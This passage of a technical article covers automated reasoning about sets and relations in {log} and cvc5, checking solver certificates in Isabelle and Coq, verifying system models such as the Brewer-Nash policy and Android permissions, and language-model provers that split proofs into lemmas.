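| Restricted quantifiers, "for every x in A" and "for some x in A" | If {log} can decide the statement inside, that statement does not mention the sets that "every" ranges over, and no "some" follows an "every" over the same set |
| Relations, with composition, converse and identity | If no constraint has the form R ∘ S = R or S ∘ R = R |

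The limits on quantifiers and on relations have a similar cause. Suppose folders count as files, and users in an office may open exactly those files that lie in a folder they may open (*opens* ∘ *contains* = *opens*). If Ana may open the payroll file, she may open a folder that contains it, then a folder that contains that folder, and so on. {log} has to name a new folder each time. In a finite office the chain must eventually return to an earlier folder, so nobody can open anything unless some folders contain each other in a circle. {log} may go on naming folders forever without reaching this conclusion. "Every employee has a manager who is an employee" leads to the same kind of chain, because the manager needs a manager too.

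Rossi and Cristiá say that such formulas are very rare in their experience, and that {log} still finishes on some of them. The pattern can be hard to spot because it may arise indirectly, through another constraint, or only after {log} has rewritten the formula several times. {log} also defines many other operations through composition, so some formulas that mention both a domain and a range are outside the decidable class even if they contain no composition. T1 mentions both, which may be part of why {log} struggled with it.

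Running {log} on a formula outside these limits is usually harmless, since the worst likely outcome is that the solver never stops. Cristiá and colleagues warn of one exception, which is that the answer can be wrong if a formula combines the sizes of sets with relations, comprehensions or restricted quantifiers. Security policies can easily produce such formulas. For example, the rule that at most two people may open the payroll file limits the size of a set that comes from the relation *opens*.

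The cause is probably how {log} recognises that a formula has solutions. If the formula has no size constraints, {log} can stop when setting all the remaining set variables to ∅ would satisfy what is left. A constraint such as |A| ≥ 1 makes this test unreliable. The resulting error would be a false counterexample, which the user could detect, rather than a false proof. But the warning covers wrong answers in general, so it would be unwise to accept *false* on such a formula either.

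A limit on the size of a set can often be stated without counting. Meng and colleagues express "fewer than three elements" by requiring the set to be a subset of {k₁, k₂} for some k₁ and k₂. The negation is just as easy to state. For the set of people who may open the file, it is that three different people may open it.

*Encoding and Reasoning about Arrays in Constraint Logic Programming with Sets* (2025) extends the decidable classes with a decision procedure for arrays, which {log} represents as functions whose domain is an interval from 1 to n.

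### The same subgoals in cvc5

The solver cvc5, which also took part in the SPARK tests, is the successor to CVC4. It is a general SMT solver, so a formula can mix sets and relations with arithmetic, text and other data. Each set operation has a rule for taking a membership statement apart and another for putting one together. To prove that intersection is commutative, the solver assumes that A ∩ B and B ∩ A differ, which means that some z is in one and not in the other. If z is in A ∩ B, the rules that Meng and colleagues give for CVC4 lead to this refutation:

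```
1  z ∈ A ∩ B        assumption
2  z ∉ B ∩ A        assumption
3  z ∈ A and z ∈ B  from 1, taking ∩ apart
4  z ∈ B ∩ A        from 3, putting ∩ together
5  false            from 2 and 4
```

The other case is the same with A and B exchanged.

The two solvers differ in what they can express and in when they are certain to stop:

| | {log} | CVC4 and cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | sets of pairs | sets of pairs, triples or longer tuples |
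| Transitive closure | no | yes |
| Sizes of sets | yes, but unsafe together with relations | yes for sets, but not part of CVC4's theory of relations |
| Infinite sets | never | possible if the formula contains quantifiers |
| Relational formulas on which the solver is certain to stop | those without the pattern R ∘ S = R | a small class without equality between relations, product or transitive closure |

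The transitive closure of a relation contains (x, z) if z can be reached from x in one or more steps. Describing delegation in a policy requires it, for instance when Ana lets Ben act for her and Ben passes that right to someone else. CVC4 splits a statement that a pair is in the closure into three cases: one step, two steps, or more. The last case can lead to endless further splits.

T1 is outside the class of problems on which CVC4 is certain to stop, because it equates relations. Any answer CVC4 gives outside that class is still correct. Meng and colleagues compared CVC4 with tools for Alloy but not with {log}, so their results don't show whether CVC4 or {log} would do better on theorems like T1.

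Whether sets can be infinite affects what a proof means. cvc5's *Theory Reference* gives the example of a formula that requires a set to contain every even number. No such set exists in {log}, but the formula has a solution under cvc5's definitions, although cvc5 cannot find it. The introduction's theorem about functions from a finite set to itself is likewise true in {log} but false wherever sets may be infinite. A proof assistant that passes subgoals to either solver must therefore make sure that the formula means the same thing in the assistant and in the solver.

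### From an answer to a checked proof

Solvers sometimes give wrong answers. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, AlloyPE, which translates Alloy models for SMT solvers, reported a proof of a property in a model of Java's types. CVC4 and the Alloy Analyzer both found counterexamples to it.

A {log} user can get a false proof by choosing the wrong form of negation. The `naf` command follows the convention of the programming language Prolog, in which a statement counts as false if the search for a solution fails. Rossi and Cristiá use it to ask for a set that does not have exactly one element. {log} returns *no*, although the empty set is such a set. Anyone who took this *no* as a proof would conclude that every set has exactly one element. {log} also switches to `naf` on its own when it has to negate a user-defined condition and the user has not supplied the negation, and it prints a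 warning only in some cases.

A counterexample can be checked by substituting its values into the formula, but {log} provides nothing to check when it answers *false*. The simplest policy is to accept that answer anyway, as {log}-ITP does, but this makes the trusted base much larger, because it then includes the code for some 175 rules, the Prolog system that runs them, and the separate arithmetic solver that {log} calls.

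A solver can also output a certificate with its answer, a record of its reasoning that a simpler, separate program can check. The five numbered lines above are a small example. To check them, a program needs only the rules for intersection and contradiction, and it does not have to search for the proof.

Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, connected cvc5 to the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle negates the goal, translates it together with some relevant lemmas, and sends it to cvc5. If cvc5 finds a refutation, it returns a certificate in the Alethe format, which has 103 rules. Isabelle compares the certificate's assumptions with those it sent, then replays the certificate, using a small tactic to prove each step as an Isabelle theorem. Isabelle's kernel checks each theorem, so a fault in cvc5 or its certificate can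 only make the replay fail.

Lachnitt and colleagues tested this on 5,000 goals from Isabelle's public archive of proofs. With up to 1,024 lemmas and five minutes per goal, cvc5 produced certificates for 2,924 goals, and Isabelle replayed 2,906 of them, or 99.4 per cent. For veriT, the solver for which Alethe was originally designed, Isabelle replayed 2,560 of 2,607 certificates, or 98.2 per cent. On the goals that both solvers proved, a replay took an average of 1.3 seconds for cvc5 and a third of a second for veriT. Failed replays often ran out of time on steps that the certificate did not justify in enough detail, such as a claim about integer inequalities stated without a reason.

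Another test, closer to everyday use, allowed ten seconds for solving and replay together. While processing its own main library, Isabelle called SMT solvers on 267 goals. It obtained checked proofs of 243 with cvc5, 257 with veriT and 119 with Z3. Isabelle uses certificates only after an external prover has succeeded and Isabelle's simpler tactics have failed to reproduce the proof, so these figures measure how often a proof passes checking, not how often a solver can find one.

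cvc5 took almost no longer to write certificates in Alethe than in its own format, but making Isabelle read them took a lot of work. Isabelle lacked some of Alethe's rules, and in places it relied on how veriT writes proofs rather than on the published format. In one case, a long search for a faulty rule showed that the problem was an underscore that another part of the program had failed to delete.

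*Extending SMTCoq, a Certified Checker for SMT (Extended Abstract)* (2016) describes SMTCoq's checker, a program written inside Coq (now Rocq) with a proof that any certificate it accepts is valid. Coq can run the checker on a whole certificate instead of building a separate theorem for each step. The checker consists of small, independent parts for different theories, so that developers can add more.

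### Certificates for sets and relations

Isabelle replays certificates in the Alethe format, which does not cover cvc5's rules for sets and relations. Alethe covers linear arithmetic, quantifiers and uninterpreted functions, about which the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Lachnitt and colleagues mention finite sets only as a possible future extension. In 2016, SMTCoq covered integer arithmetic and uninterpreted functions without quantifiers, and its developers were working on adding machine integers. The list of rules for cvc5's own proof format includes one for showing that two values are different, with an explanation of how it applies to sets, but Isabelle would need these steps in Alethe.

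A user can get around this by describing sets with axioms instead of relying on the solver's built-in rules. For example, an axiom can state that x is in A ∩ B exactly when x is in A and x is in B. The solver then treats membership as an uninterpreted function, and its certificate uses only steps that Alethe already covers. But this makes the solver weaker. When Meng and colleagues ran CVC4 both ways on their two sets of Alloy models, it proved 27 properties with the built-in rules and 17 with axioms.

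Other provers do better when they turn such axioms into rewriting rules. *Checking Zenon Modulo Proofs in Dedukti* (2015) reports on 12,876 verification conditions from industrial projects that used B, one of the notations based on sets and relations. The prover Zenon Modulo proved 10,340 of them, about 80 per cent, and wrote a certificate for each. Dedukti, a separate proof checker, accepted all the certificates. Certificates for reasoning about sets are therefore feasible at industrial scale, but the solvers with specialised rules still lack them.

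{log} is one of these solvers, and it produces no certificate. It could be changed to record each rule it applies, so that a proof assistant could replay the steps. Alternatively, the solver could be built inside the proof assistant. Someone would prove each of {log}'s rules as a lemma and write a tactic that applies them in the same order as {log}. Cristiá and colleagues seem to have something close to this in mind when they propose integrating {log}'s rewriting system into the large proof assistants. The three-way rule for unions, for instance, is an elementary fact about sets. Proving 175 such lemmas would be tedious, but it would only have to be done once. The tactic would not need a proof that it always stops, because a run that never ends produces no theorem.

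The work on Isabelle gives some reason to expect this would succeed. cvc5 uses hundreds of rewriting rules to simplify formulas, and an existing tool automatically turns many of these rules into Isabelle lemmas. When Lachnitt and colleagues tried such lemmas on 9,468 steps from cvc5's certificates, Isabelle could check 98 per cent of the steps.

{log}'s rules are harder to reproduce than cvc5's rewriting rules in one respect, because they don't only replace an expression with an equal one but also split into cases and introduce new names, such as N₁ for what is left of A without t. A proof assistant must justify each new name by showing that such a set exists. Lachnitt and colleagues met the same difficulty on a small scale, as the only cvc5 steps they could not translate into Alethe were those that introduced new names without a proper justification. Every theorem imported into Isabelle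 from {log} would also need the hypothesis that its sets are finite, because Isabelle's sets can be infinite.

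## Generating and splitting the verification conditions of a whole system

In the examples so far, a person stated each theorem and a solver helped to prove it. A system with 20 operations and 15 invariants has 300 verification conditions of the form "this operation preserves this invariant". Few people would write them all without a mistake, and a wrong condition can hide a fault in the system. In *Using a Set Constraint Solver for Program Verification*, Cristiá, Rossi and Frydman (2017) used {log} to verify programs that work on lists, but programmers still had to produce the conditions themselves. {log} now includes a generator that derives them from a description of the system.

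### The conditions for a birthday book

Cristiá and colleagues explain the generator with the birthday book from earlier. Its state consists of two variables: *known*, a set of names, and *birthday*, a relation from names to dates. Both are empty at first. There are two invariants, D and F:

- D: the domain of *birthday* is *known*.
- F: *birthday* is a partial function, so nobody has two birthdays.

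An operation is a formula that relates the state before it to the state after it. If a prime marks the values afterwards, the operation *add*, for a name n and a date d, allows two cases:

- n ∉ known, known′ = known ∪ {n} and birthday′ = birthday ∪ {(n, d)}
- n ∈ known, known′ = known and birthday′ = birthday

In the second case the name is already in the book, so nothing changes. Another operation looks up a person's birthday, and a final one lists everyone whose birthday is today. {log} can also run these formulas as a program by taking the values before an operation and solving for the values after it, so a user can try the model on a few examples before proving anything.

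The generator turns this description into conditions such as these:

| Condition | Formula that {log} receives | Answer if all is well |
|---|---|---|
| The initial state satisfies D | known = ∅, birthday = ∅ and D | a solution |
| *Add* can happen and change something | *add*, with a state after that differs from the state before | a solution |
| *Add* preserves F | F and *add*, but not F′ | *false* |

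Because the model here has a single initial state, a solution to the formula in the top row proves that this state satisfies D. If a model allowed several initial states, a solution would show only that at least one of them satisfies D.

The condition that *add* can happen is needed because a broken operation could pass every other test. Suppose a typo made *add* require both n ∈ known and n ∉ known. The operation could never execute, so it could never break an invariant, and {log} would report that it preserves all of them.

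There is one condition for each invariant, one for each operation, and one for each pair of an operation and an invariant. Cristiá (2024), in the class notes *From B Specifications to {log} Forgrams*, joins D and F into a single invariant. With three operations, that makes 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 conditions, all of which {log} proves at the first attempt. Industrial models are far larger. Atelier B's *ATB proof system* (2018) describes a project in the B notation with 23,000 conditions, of which the tool proved 83 per cent automatically, leaving about 3,900.

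### Why the generator assumes only one invariant

In symbols, the textbook condition that an operation O preserves an invariant I_k is:

(I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ … ∧ Iₙ) ∧ O ⇒ I_k′

{log}'s generator, as described earlier, starts with fewer hypotheses:

I_k ∧ O ⇒ I_k′

The short form can be false when the long one is true, so the generator will sometimes give {log} a false condition to prove. Cristiá and colleagues accept this because a missing hypothesis produces a counterexample, whereas surplus hypotheses can make {log} run out of time, so the user doesn't know whether the condition is true.

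The condition that *add* preserves F fails in this way. With readable names in place of {log}'s symbols, the counterexample mentioned earlier is:

```
before   known = {}       birthday = {(Ana, 1 May)}
add      n = Ana          d = 2 June
after    known = {Ana}    birthday = {(Ana, 1 May), (Ana, 2 June)}
```

The state before the operation satisfies F but violates D, the missing hypothesis. With D added, n ∉ known implies that no pair in *birthday* begins with n before the operation. The new pair is then the only one that begins with n, and the proof succeeds. The proof that *add* preserves D does not require F, because *add* puts n into both *known* and the domain of *birthday*.

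Using D in the proof of F is not circular, even though D still needs its own proof, because the hypotheses describe the state before the operation and the conclusion describes the state after it. If all the invariants hold at the start, they hold after one operation, and therefore after two. But a proof that uses D does not establish F until {log} has also proved the conditions for D. Users currently add such hypotheses by hand, which Cristiá and colleagues call cumbersome and error-prone. They would like a command that checks whether a hypothesis is safe before adding it.

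Some counterexamples satisfy every invariant. Cristiá gives students a faulty version of *add* that omits the check n ∉ known. Starting from a correct book in which Ana is known and her birthday is 1 May, this version can add 2 June as a second birthday for her. D and F both hold beforehand, so assuming them can't make the proof succeed, and the operation has to change. In a larger model, the system might never reach a state that satisfies all the listed invariants. The remedy would then be to find and prove another invariant that excludes that state.

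### Landing gear, and the distance from model to program

Boniol and Wiels, in *Landing gear system*, proposed the system that moves an aircraft's landing gear and the doors in front of it as a benchmark for verification tools. Other researchers modelled it in Event-B, a successor to B, using Rodin, a tool that generates the verification conditions. Cristiá and Rossi (2021), in *An Automatically Verified Prototype of a Landing Gear System*, then translated the model and its conditions into {log}. In one operation, for example, a gear starts to extend, which can happen only if that gear is retracted and all the doors are open. Afterwards the model no longer lists the gear as retracted.

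*A Set-Theoretic Decision Procedure for Quantifier-Free, Decidable Languages Extended with Restricted Quantifiers* (2022), by the same two researchers, reports that {log} discharged all 465 conditions in less than five minutes. According to Cristiá and colleagues, {log} discharged 60 per cent on the first run, when it started with a single invariant as hypothesis, and the vast majority of the rest needed just one more hypothesis. If the percentage refers to the same 465 conditions, someone or something had to find hypotheses for about 186 of them. The five minutes cover only the computing time for the finished conditions, not that search.

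All of this concerns a model of the landing gear. {log} can run the model as a prototype, but too slowly for most uses, so engineers would write the real program in another language. Users of B get from a model to a program by refinement. They write a series of increasingly concrete versions, ending with an executable program, and prove that each version agrees with the one before it. {log} has no structured support for such proofs, but it can generate test cases from a model, which engineers can use to compare the real program with the model. For *add*, one set of tests consists of an empty book, a book that contains someone else, and a book that already contains the new name. These tests can expose a difference between the program and the model, but they can't prove that there is none.

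### Android permissions: 27 properties from a Coq proof

Android's permissions system controls which of a phone's data and functions each app may use, much as an office might control which files an AI agent may open. De Luca and Luna had specified an idealised version in Coq and proved properties of it in about 23,000 lines, of which 18,000 are proof. In *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Android Permissions System* (2022), Cristiá, De Luca and Luna encoded the model in {log} to find out how much of that proof a solver could replace.

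The study covers 27 properties, and {log} proved 24 of them automatically:

| Properties | Number | Queries to {log} | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance lemmas | 13 | 756 | 920 s |
| Security properties that {log} proved | 11 | 45 | 381 s |
| Security properties left in Coq | 3 | | |

An invariance lemma about a whole system splits naturally because each operation can have its own query, or several if it has several cases. Here each lemma became 58 queries on average, and a query took little more than a second. The security properties split into only about four queries each, which averaged eight and a half seconds per query. The whole run took about 22 minutes.

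Cristiá, De Luca and Luna do not name the three properties that stayed in Coq, but all three are security properties on which {log} did not finish in a reasonable time. Their Coq proofs total fewer than 500 lines, less than 3 per cent of the original proof, so the solver did not fail mainly on the longest proofs.

The comparison favours {log} in one respect, because De Luca and Luna had already proved all 27 properties. The researchers therefore knew that each query should succeed if they had translated the model correctly. With a new system, they would also have had to find out which conditions were false and which invariants were missing. The short computing time also doesn't include the human work of encoding the model and arranging the queries.

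The two sets of proofs don't deserve quite the same trust either. Coq's kernel checked the original 18,000 lines, whereas the new results depend on {log} being correct. They also depend on the translation, because if the {log} model differs from the Coq model in some detail, the new proofs are about a different system.

### A wall between competing clients

A consultancy that advises two rival banks must keep each bank's secrets from the other. Brewer and Nash published a policy for this in 1989, usually called a Chinese Wall policy. It is the model mentioned earlier in which 30 of 35 conditions needed no added hypotheses. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024), Capozucca, Horne and colleagues set out to check all four of the model's theorems by machine.

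Capozucca and colleagues first had to settle what the policy meant, because Brewer and Nash had never defined the flow of information. It was unclear whether permission to write to a file included permission to read it. The team could not agree on this, so they modelled both interpretations.

In the model, each file belongs to one company, and each company belongs to one class of competitors, such as banks. The relation N pairs people with the files they may read, and W pairs them with the files they may write to. A special group of files holds sanitised data, which is safe for anyone to see. The two main invariants are:

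- The simple security rule: if somebody may read two files, the files belong to the same company or to companies in different classes.
- The \*-property (pronounced "star property"): if somebody may read one file and write to another, both files belong to the same company, or the file they read is sanitised.

The simple security rule is not enough by itself. Suppose Ana may write to an oil company's file and asks to read a file from the first bank. The rule allows this because banks and oil companies don't compete. But Ana could then copy the bank's secrets into the oil company's file, which Ben may read even though he has already read the second bank's files. The model includes a version of the read operation that checks only the simple security rule, and {log} reported that this version does not preserve the \*-property.

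There are two ways to repair it. The system can refuse Ana's request, or it can grant the request and withdraw her permission to write to other companies' files. {log} proved that both versions preserve the \*-property.

Another theorem is that if every company in a class has had its data read by some consultant, there are at least as many consultants as companies in that class. Stating this directly would combine set sizes with relations, and {log} can give wrong answers on that combination. Capozucca and colleagues avoid counting by adding a variable that records, for each class, which consultant has read which company's data. {log} proves that each of these records is always a partial function, so no consultant is paired with two companies in the same class. Further invariants ensure that the records agree with N. Every company whose data has been read appears in the record for its class,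 so there cannot be more of these companies than consultants. This last step is a standard fact about functions, which people supply outside {log}.

### From one operation to every sequence of operations

Each condition from the generator concerns the initial state or a single operation. By induction, an invariant holds after any number of operations if it holds at the start and every operation preserves it. {log} proves these two premises but does not carry out the induction. This hardly matters for an ordinary invariant, because the inductive argument is the same for every system.

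Brewer and Nash's theorem about information flow is harder, because a flow is a sequence of operations. Information can flow from file x to file z if, say, Ana reads x and later writes to y, and then Ben reads y and later writes to z. A flow can involve any number of people, with any other operations in between. Ana might lose her permission to write to y before Ben writes to z, so the permissions along the path may never all exist at once. Inspecting the permissions in any one state could therefore miss the flow.

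The theorem is that if information can flow from one file to another, then either the first file is sanitised or both belong to the same company. Capozucca and colleagues divide the proof between {log} and Coq:

1. {log} proves some facts about a single operation. It preserves the \*-property and never removes anyone's permission to read. After somebody reads a file, the pair is in N, and after somebody writes to a file, the pair is in W.
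2. In Coq, induction on the number of operations extends these facts to sequences of any length.
3. Also in Coq, induction on the number of links in the path proves the theorem.

For step 3, we assume the theorem for all paths with k links and extend such a path, from x to y, by one link in which Ben reads y and later writes to z. The pair (Ben, y) enters N when he reads y, and it is still there when he writes to z, because nobody loses permission to read. At that moment (Ben, z) is in W. The \*-property implies that y and z belong to the same company or that y is sanitised. By assumption, x is sanitised or belongs to the same company as y. If x is sanitised, the theorem holds. If x and y belong to the same company, then either z belongs to it as well, or y is sanitised, in which case x is also sanitised because sanitised files form a group of their own.

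Coq does not check {log}'s part of this proof. Capozucca and colleagues entered the results of step 1 into Coq as axioms, and also used axioms to pass the results of step 2 to step 3. Coq's kernel checks that the conclusions follow from the axioms. A person has to check that each axiom matches what {log} proved, because Coq would accept the theorem even if an axiom were slightly too strong. The proof about the self-steering car uses the same arrangement, with a neural network verifier in place of {log}.

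They give two reasons for not doing the induction in {log}. A user would have to enter the parts of the induction as separate problems, with no formal guarantee that the conclusion follows from them. The formulas also lie outside every class for which {log} is a decision procedure.

The division of labour depends on details of the policy. Some designs would withdraw read permission as well as write permission. N could then shrink, which would contradict one of the facts in step 1, and somebody would have to find a new proof.

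### Generating the conditions inside a proof assistant

{log}'s generator is also part of the trusted base. If a bug made it omit a condition, every remaining proof could succeed even though the system had a fault. A proof assistant can remove this risk by generating the conditions itself, in steps that its kernel checks, and it can also perform the induction. The finished theorem is then about the system, and no axioms are needed to connect two programs.

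The obstacle has been the speed of generating verification conditions. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers said that doing this in proof assistants "has not scaled so far". Adam Chlipala's research group had documented the problem for Rocq, and the developers found the same problem in Lean.

Andres Erbsen, an engineer at Google, reduced it to a tiny example. A program reads a number into b, copies it to a, and then repeats two commands n times:

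```
input b
a := b
a := a + a
a := a - b
```

The theorem is that the program leaves the memory unchanged and that a ends up equal to the number the program read. A person sees at once that doubling b and subtracting b gives b again. A proof in Lean goes through the program one command at a time, applying the rule for that command and recording the new values of the variables. With Lean's standard framework for writing tactics, the time this takes grows faster than the length of the program.

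Lean's developers propose to save time by applying rules faster, keeping a single shared copy of any part that recurs in a formula, and reusing the simplifier's data from one step to the next. Without such measures, a tool can end up reprocessing the whole record of earlier commands at every step. If the time for each step were proportional to the length of that record, the thousandth step would take a thousand times as long as the first, and doubling the length of a program would roughly quadruple the time needed to verify it.

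They have built these remedies into a new framework called SymM. On Erbsen's example, its running time grows linearly with program length up to n = 1,000, the largest size they report. They also moved Velvet, a program verifier built in Lean, to SymM. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny, an established verifier that relies on the solver Z3 and has a much larger trusted base. In preliminary results, Velvet is now faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 test programs and competitive on the other three.

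The developers designed SymM for projects with thousands of conditions, such as a planned verification of the messaging program Signal, which they say would otherwise be "too slow and painful". It is too early to know whether the gains will hold at that size. A faster generator also still needs a solver for the conditions it produces, which is a further difficulty for policies like Brewer and Nash's. Lean's built-in solver, `grind`, produces proofs that the kernel can check, but the specialised procedures the developers list for it cover arithmetic and algebra. Lean would still need something like {log}'s rules for sets and relations to handle conditions about who may read and write which files.

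## Using language models to find the split

Even with a fast generator and a strong solver, somebody has to find the intermediate statements. For theorem T1, the statement was the lemma auxT, which states that g ⊆ h. For the birthday book it was the invariant D, and for Brewer and Nash's policy it was a few facts about single operations. Finding them used to take an expert. Language models can now propose such statements. Many of their proposals are bad, but a bad one normally only wastes time.

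### From an outline with gaps to a checked proof

Most current systems use much the same loop. In the version for Lean that Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe, it has these steps:

1. The model tries to prove the goal directly. It writes an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, translates it into Lean, and revises the code when Lean reports errors.
2. If this fails, the model writes an outline, which consists of a few lemmas without proofs and a proof of the goal that uses them. In Lean, the word `sorry` marks each gap.
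3. Lean checks the outline as if the lemmas were true. LEAP allows gaps only in the lemmas, so once Lean accepts the outline, proving all the lemmas is enough to prove the goal.
4. Each lemma becomes a subgoal, and the loop starts again at step 1.
5. If a lemma resists, the model splits it further or writes a different outline.
6. When no gaps are left, the kernel checks the assembled proof.

For T1, a model might write this outline (in simplified notation):

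```
lemma auxT
  if    f is a partial function, ran f = B,
        dom g = B and f ∘ g = f ∘ h
  then  g ⊆ h
  proof: sorry

theorem T1: g = h
  g ⊆ h   by auxT
  h ⊆ g   by auxT, with g and h exchanged
```

Only auxT remains to be proved. {log} proved almost the same statement in seconds. With a weaker solver, the model could split auxT again, following the hand proof, with one gap for "f contains a pair (a, b)", another for "(a, c) is in f ∘ h", and so on.

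An outline can pass step 3 and still be useless because one of its lemmas is false. Suppose the model leaves the hypothesis ran f = B out of auxT. T1 still follows from the lemma, so Lean accepts the outline. But the department with no employees now makes the lemma false, and the system could spend hours trying to prove it. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests every proposed lemma on random inputs before trying to prove it.

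A lemma can also be true but no easier than the goal. Kung and colleagues show a case in which the model unfolded the definitions in a goal, folded them up again one step later, and arrived at a subgoal identical to the original. To prevent this, LEAP uses a language model to review each outline and reject those that don't make the problem simpler. With the reviewer, LEAP solved one hard competition problem within two attempts, but without it, all eight attempts failed. One problem isn't enough to show how much the reviewer helps in general.

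Other systems vary the loop. In the one that *MechMath* (2026) describes, the model writes a complete proof and a program puts `sorry` in place of the parts that Lean rejects, so the model's mistakes determine where the proof splits. In *Hilbert*, Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025) have a model restate each gap as a separate theorem, so it can leave out hypotheses that the subgoal doesn't need, much as a user of {log}-ITP does with `drop`.

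### How much of the gain comes from splitting

The method goes back to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, by Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022). They used Codex, an early OpenAI model, to turn an informal proof into an outline for Isabelle, whose automatic provers then tried to fill the gaps. The method did not split gaps any further, so an outline failed if the provers left any gap unfilled. They tested it on miniF2F, a set of 488 problems, mostly from high-school mathematics competitions. On the half reserved for testing, the automatic provers solved 20.9 per cent alone, 39.3 per cent with outlines based on human proofs, and 38.9 per cent when a language model wrote the informal proofs too.

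In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) divided the work between two language models. A large general model wrote the outlines, and a much smaller one, trained on Lean, proved the subgoals. The researchers used the resulting proofs to train a new large model, which solved 88.9 per cent of the miniF2F test problems but only 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates.

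When a subgoal is too hard to prove, Hilbert splits it again, up to five levels deep. It solved 99.2 per cent of the miniF2F test problems and 462 of 660 Putnam problems (70 per cent). On miniF2F, its prover model solved 75 per cent with four attempts per problem and no splitting, and two levels of splitting raised this to 98.4 per cent. But splitting uses far more computing. With 8,192 independent attempts per problem, the same prover reached 92.2 per cent without splitting, so repetition alone could have produced most of the gain on these easier problems.

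Hilbert solved 70 per cent of the Putnam problems when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the outlines, but only 13.3 per cent when the weaker gpt-oss-120b wrote them, about the same as the prover model solved by itself. This suggests that splitting helps little unless the splits are good, although the outline-writing model also proves some subgoals itself, which accounts for part of the difference.

Kung and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of splitting, because they used one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, throughout. Their test has 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half of them basic and half advanced.

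| Method | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 128 independent attempts at a whole proof | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| One attempt, with up to 20 revisions after error messages | 36.6% | not reported |
| Splitting, with no lemmas shared between branches | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| Splitting, with shared lemmas | 83.3% | 56.7% |

On the basic problems, splitting doubled the model's success rate compared with error messages alone. The comparison still isn't perfectly fair, because a run with splitting can make many more attempts in total. Sharing lemmas helps because different branches often need the same fact, and LEAP then has to prove it only once. Each set has only 30 problems, so ten percentage points is three problems.

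LEAP also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, where the median human score was 2 out of 120. It also wrote more than 5,000 lines of Lean to prove part of a result about a problem posed by Donald Knuth. The informal argument took about 20 pages.

### Invariants and assertions for programs

In program verification, the intermediate statements are often annotations. For a loop, a Dafny user has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and after every pass. The invariant splits one question about the whole loop into three: whether the invariant holds at the start, whether a single pass preserves it, and whether it implies the desired result when the loop ends.

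Binary search, for example, looks for a number x in a sorted list by repeatedly narrowing the range where x could be. A suitable invariant is that x does not occur outside the current range. This is true at the start because the range is the whole list, and it stays true because each pass discards only positions where x cannot be. If the range becomes empty, x is not in the list.

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed all annotations from 110 Dafny programs, leaving the code, English comments and some tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then worked in parallel to write the annotations, including the formal specifications. They succeeded on 57.3 per cent of the programs with five independent attempts, and on 98.2 per cent within eight rounds when they received Dafny's error messages and could repair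 their work.

Finding the intermediate statements is still the hard part, even for language models. The programs were short, averaging about 23 lines, and the models failed on the two that needed many lemmas (four and ten in the human solutions). Faria and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results from all the language models and settings they tried. Other things being equal, each extra helper, meaning a lemma or assertion that guides the solver, reduced the odds of success by about 44 per cent, while an extra line of code reduced them by only 7 per cent.

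Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why splitting is harder for programs than for mathematics. A model can learn from the many mathematical proofs in textbooks, but hardly any text explains how to prove a program correct. Each program also defines its own functions, and no library has lemmas about them.

To compare possible splits, they count the operators in each statement, such as "and", "for all" or a function that filters a list. If d(G) is the count for the goal and d(L₁), …, d(Lₖ) are the counts for the lemmas, the score is roughly

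1 − max d(Lᵢ) / d(G)

The score is 0 if the lemmas don't imply the goal or if a random test refutes one of them. In one example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8, which gives a score of about 1 − 8/18, or 0.56. The exact formula also gives some weight to the smaller lemmas. Although the count is crude, the underlying measure correctly ranks a random pair of tasks, one that the system proved and one that it didn't, about 90 per cent of the time.

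A small model, trained to write both the splits and the proofs, solved 62 per cent of 427 Lean verification tasks. The best system without this kind of splitting solved 23.8 per cent, though with a different computing budget. Random tests showed that 47 of the 427 theorems were false, meaning that the program or its specification was wrong. The model proved about 70 per cent of the rest. Splitting also helped gpt-oss-120b, which was not trained for this task, raising its success rate on one set of 189 tasks from 20.1 to 44.9 per cent.

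Depending on the set of tasks, 45 to 59 per cent of the splits the system proposed did not prove the goal even with the lemmas assumed, and in 32 to 46 per cent of runs a random test refuted at least one lemma. Failing branches can also use up the computing budget. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies the same loop to Lean programs and limits how long a failing branch can continue.

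Zhang and colleagues measured how much their system gains in Rocq from combining a language model, GPT-5.2, with CoqHammer. They allowed ten minutes per theorem.

| Theorems | CoqHammer alone | Splitting without CoqHammer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from various Rocq projects | 19% | 41% | 55% |
| 100 from a project on graphs | 22% | 23% | 52% |
| 58 translated from Verus, a verifier for Rust programs | 0% | 9% | 16% |

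On the graph theorems, the combination proved more than twice as many as either part alone. The separate parts reach only 40 per cent, even counting every theorem that at least one of them proved. The lemma about the largest degree in a graph, which the system split into twelve goals, illustrates why. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a complete proof, all eight attempts had the right plan of proving two inequalities, but each relied on lemmas that did not exist. CoqHammer, by contrast, could prove small goals but could not plan the proof.

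The system does poorly on the theorems from Verus because many of the subgoals are still too hard for CoqHammer. It also tends to fail on proofs that are one long chain of rewriting steps, with no obvious place to split.

Larger projects still combine models with human experts. In their June 2026 talk, Lean's developers describe how Ilya Sergey verified the part of the Move programming language that stops programs from misusing references to data. The Lean development has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but new proof strategies, including some helper lemmas, required human insight.

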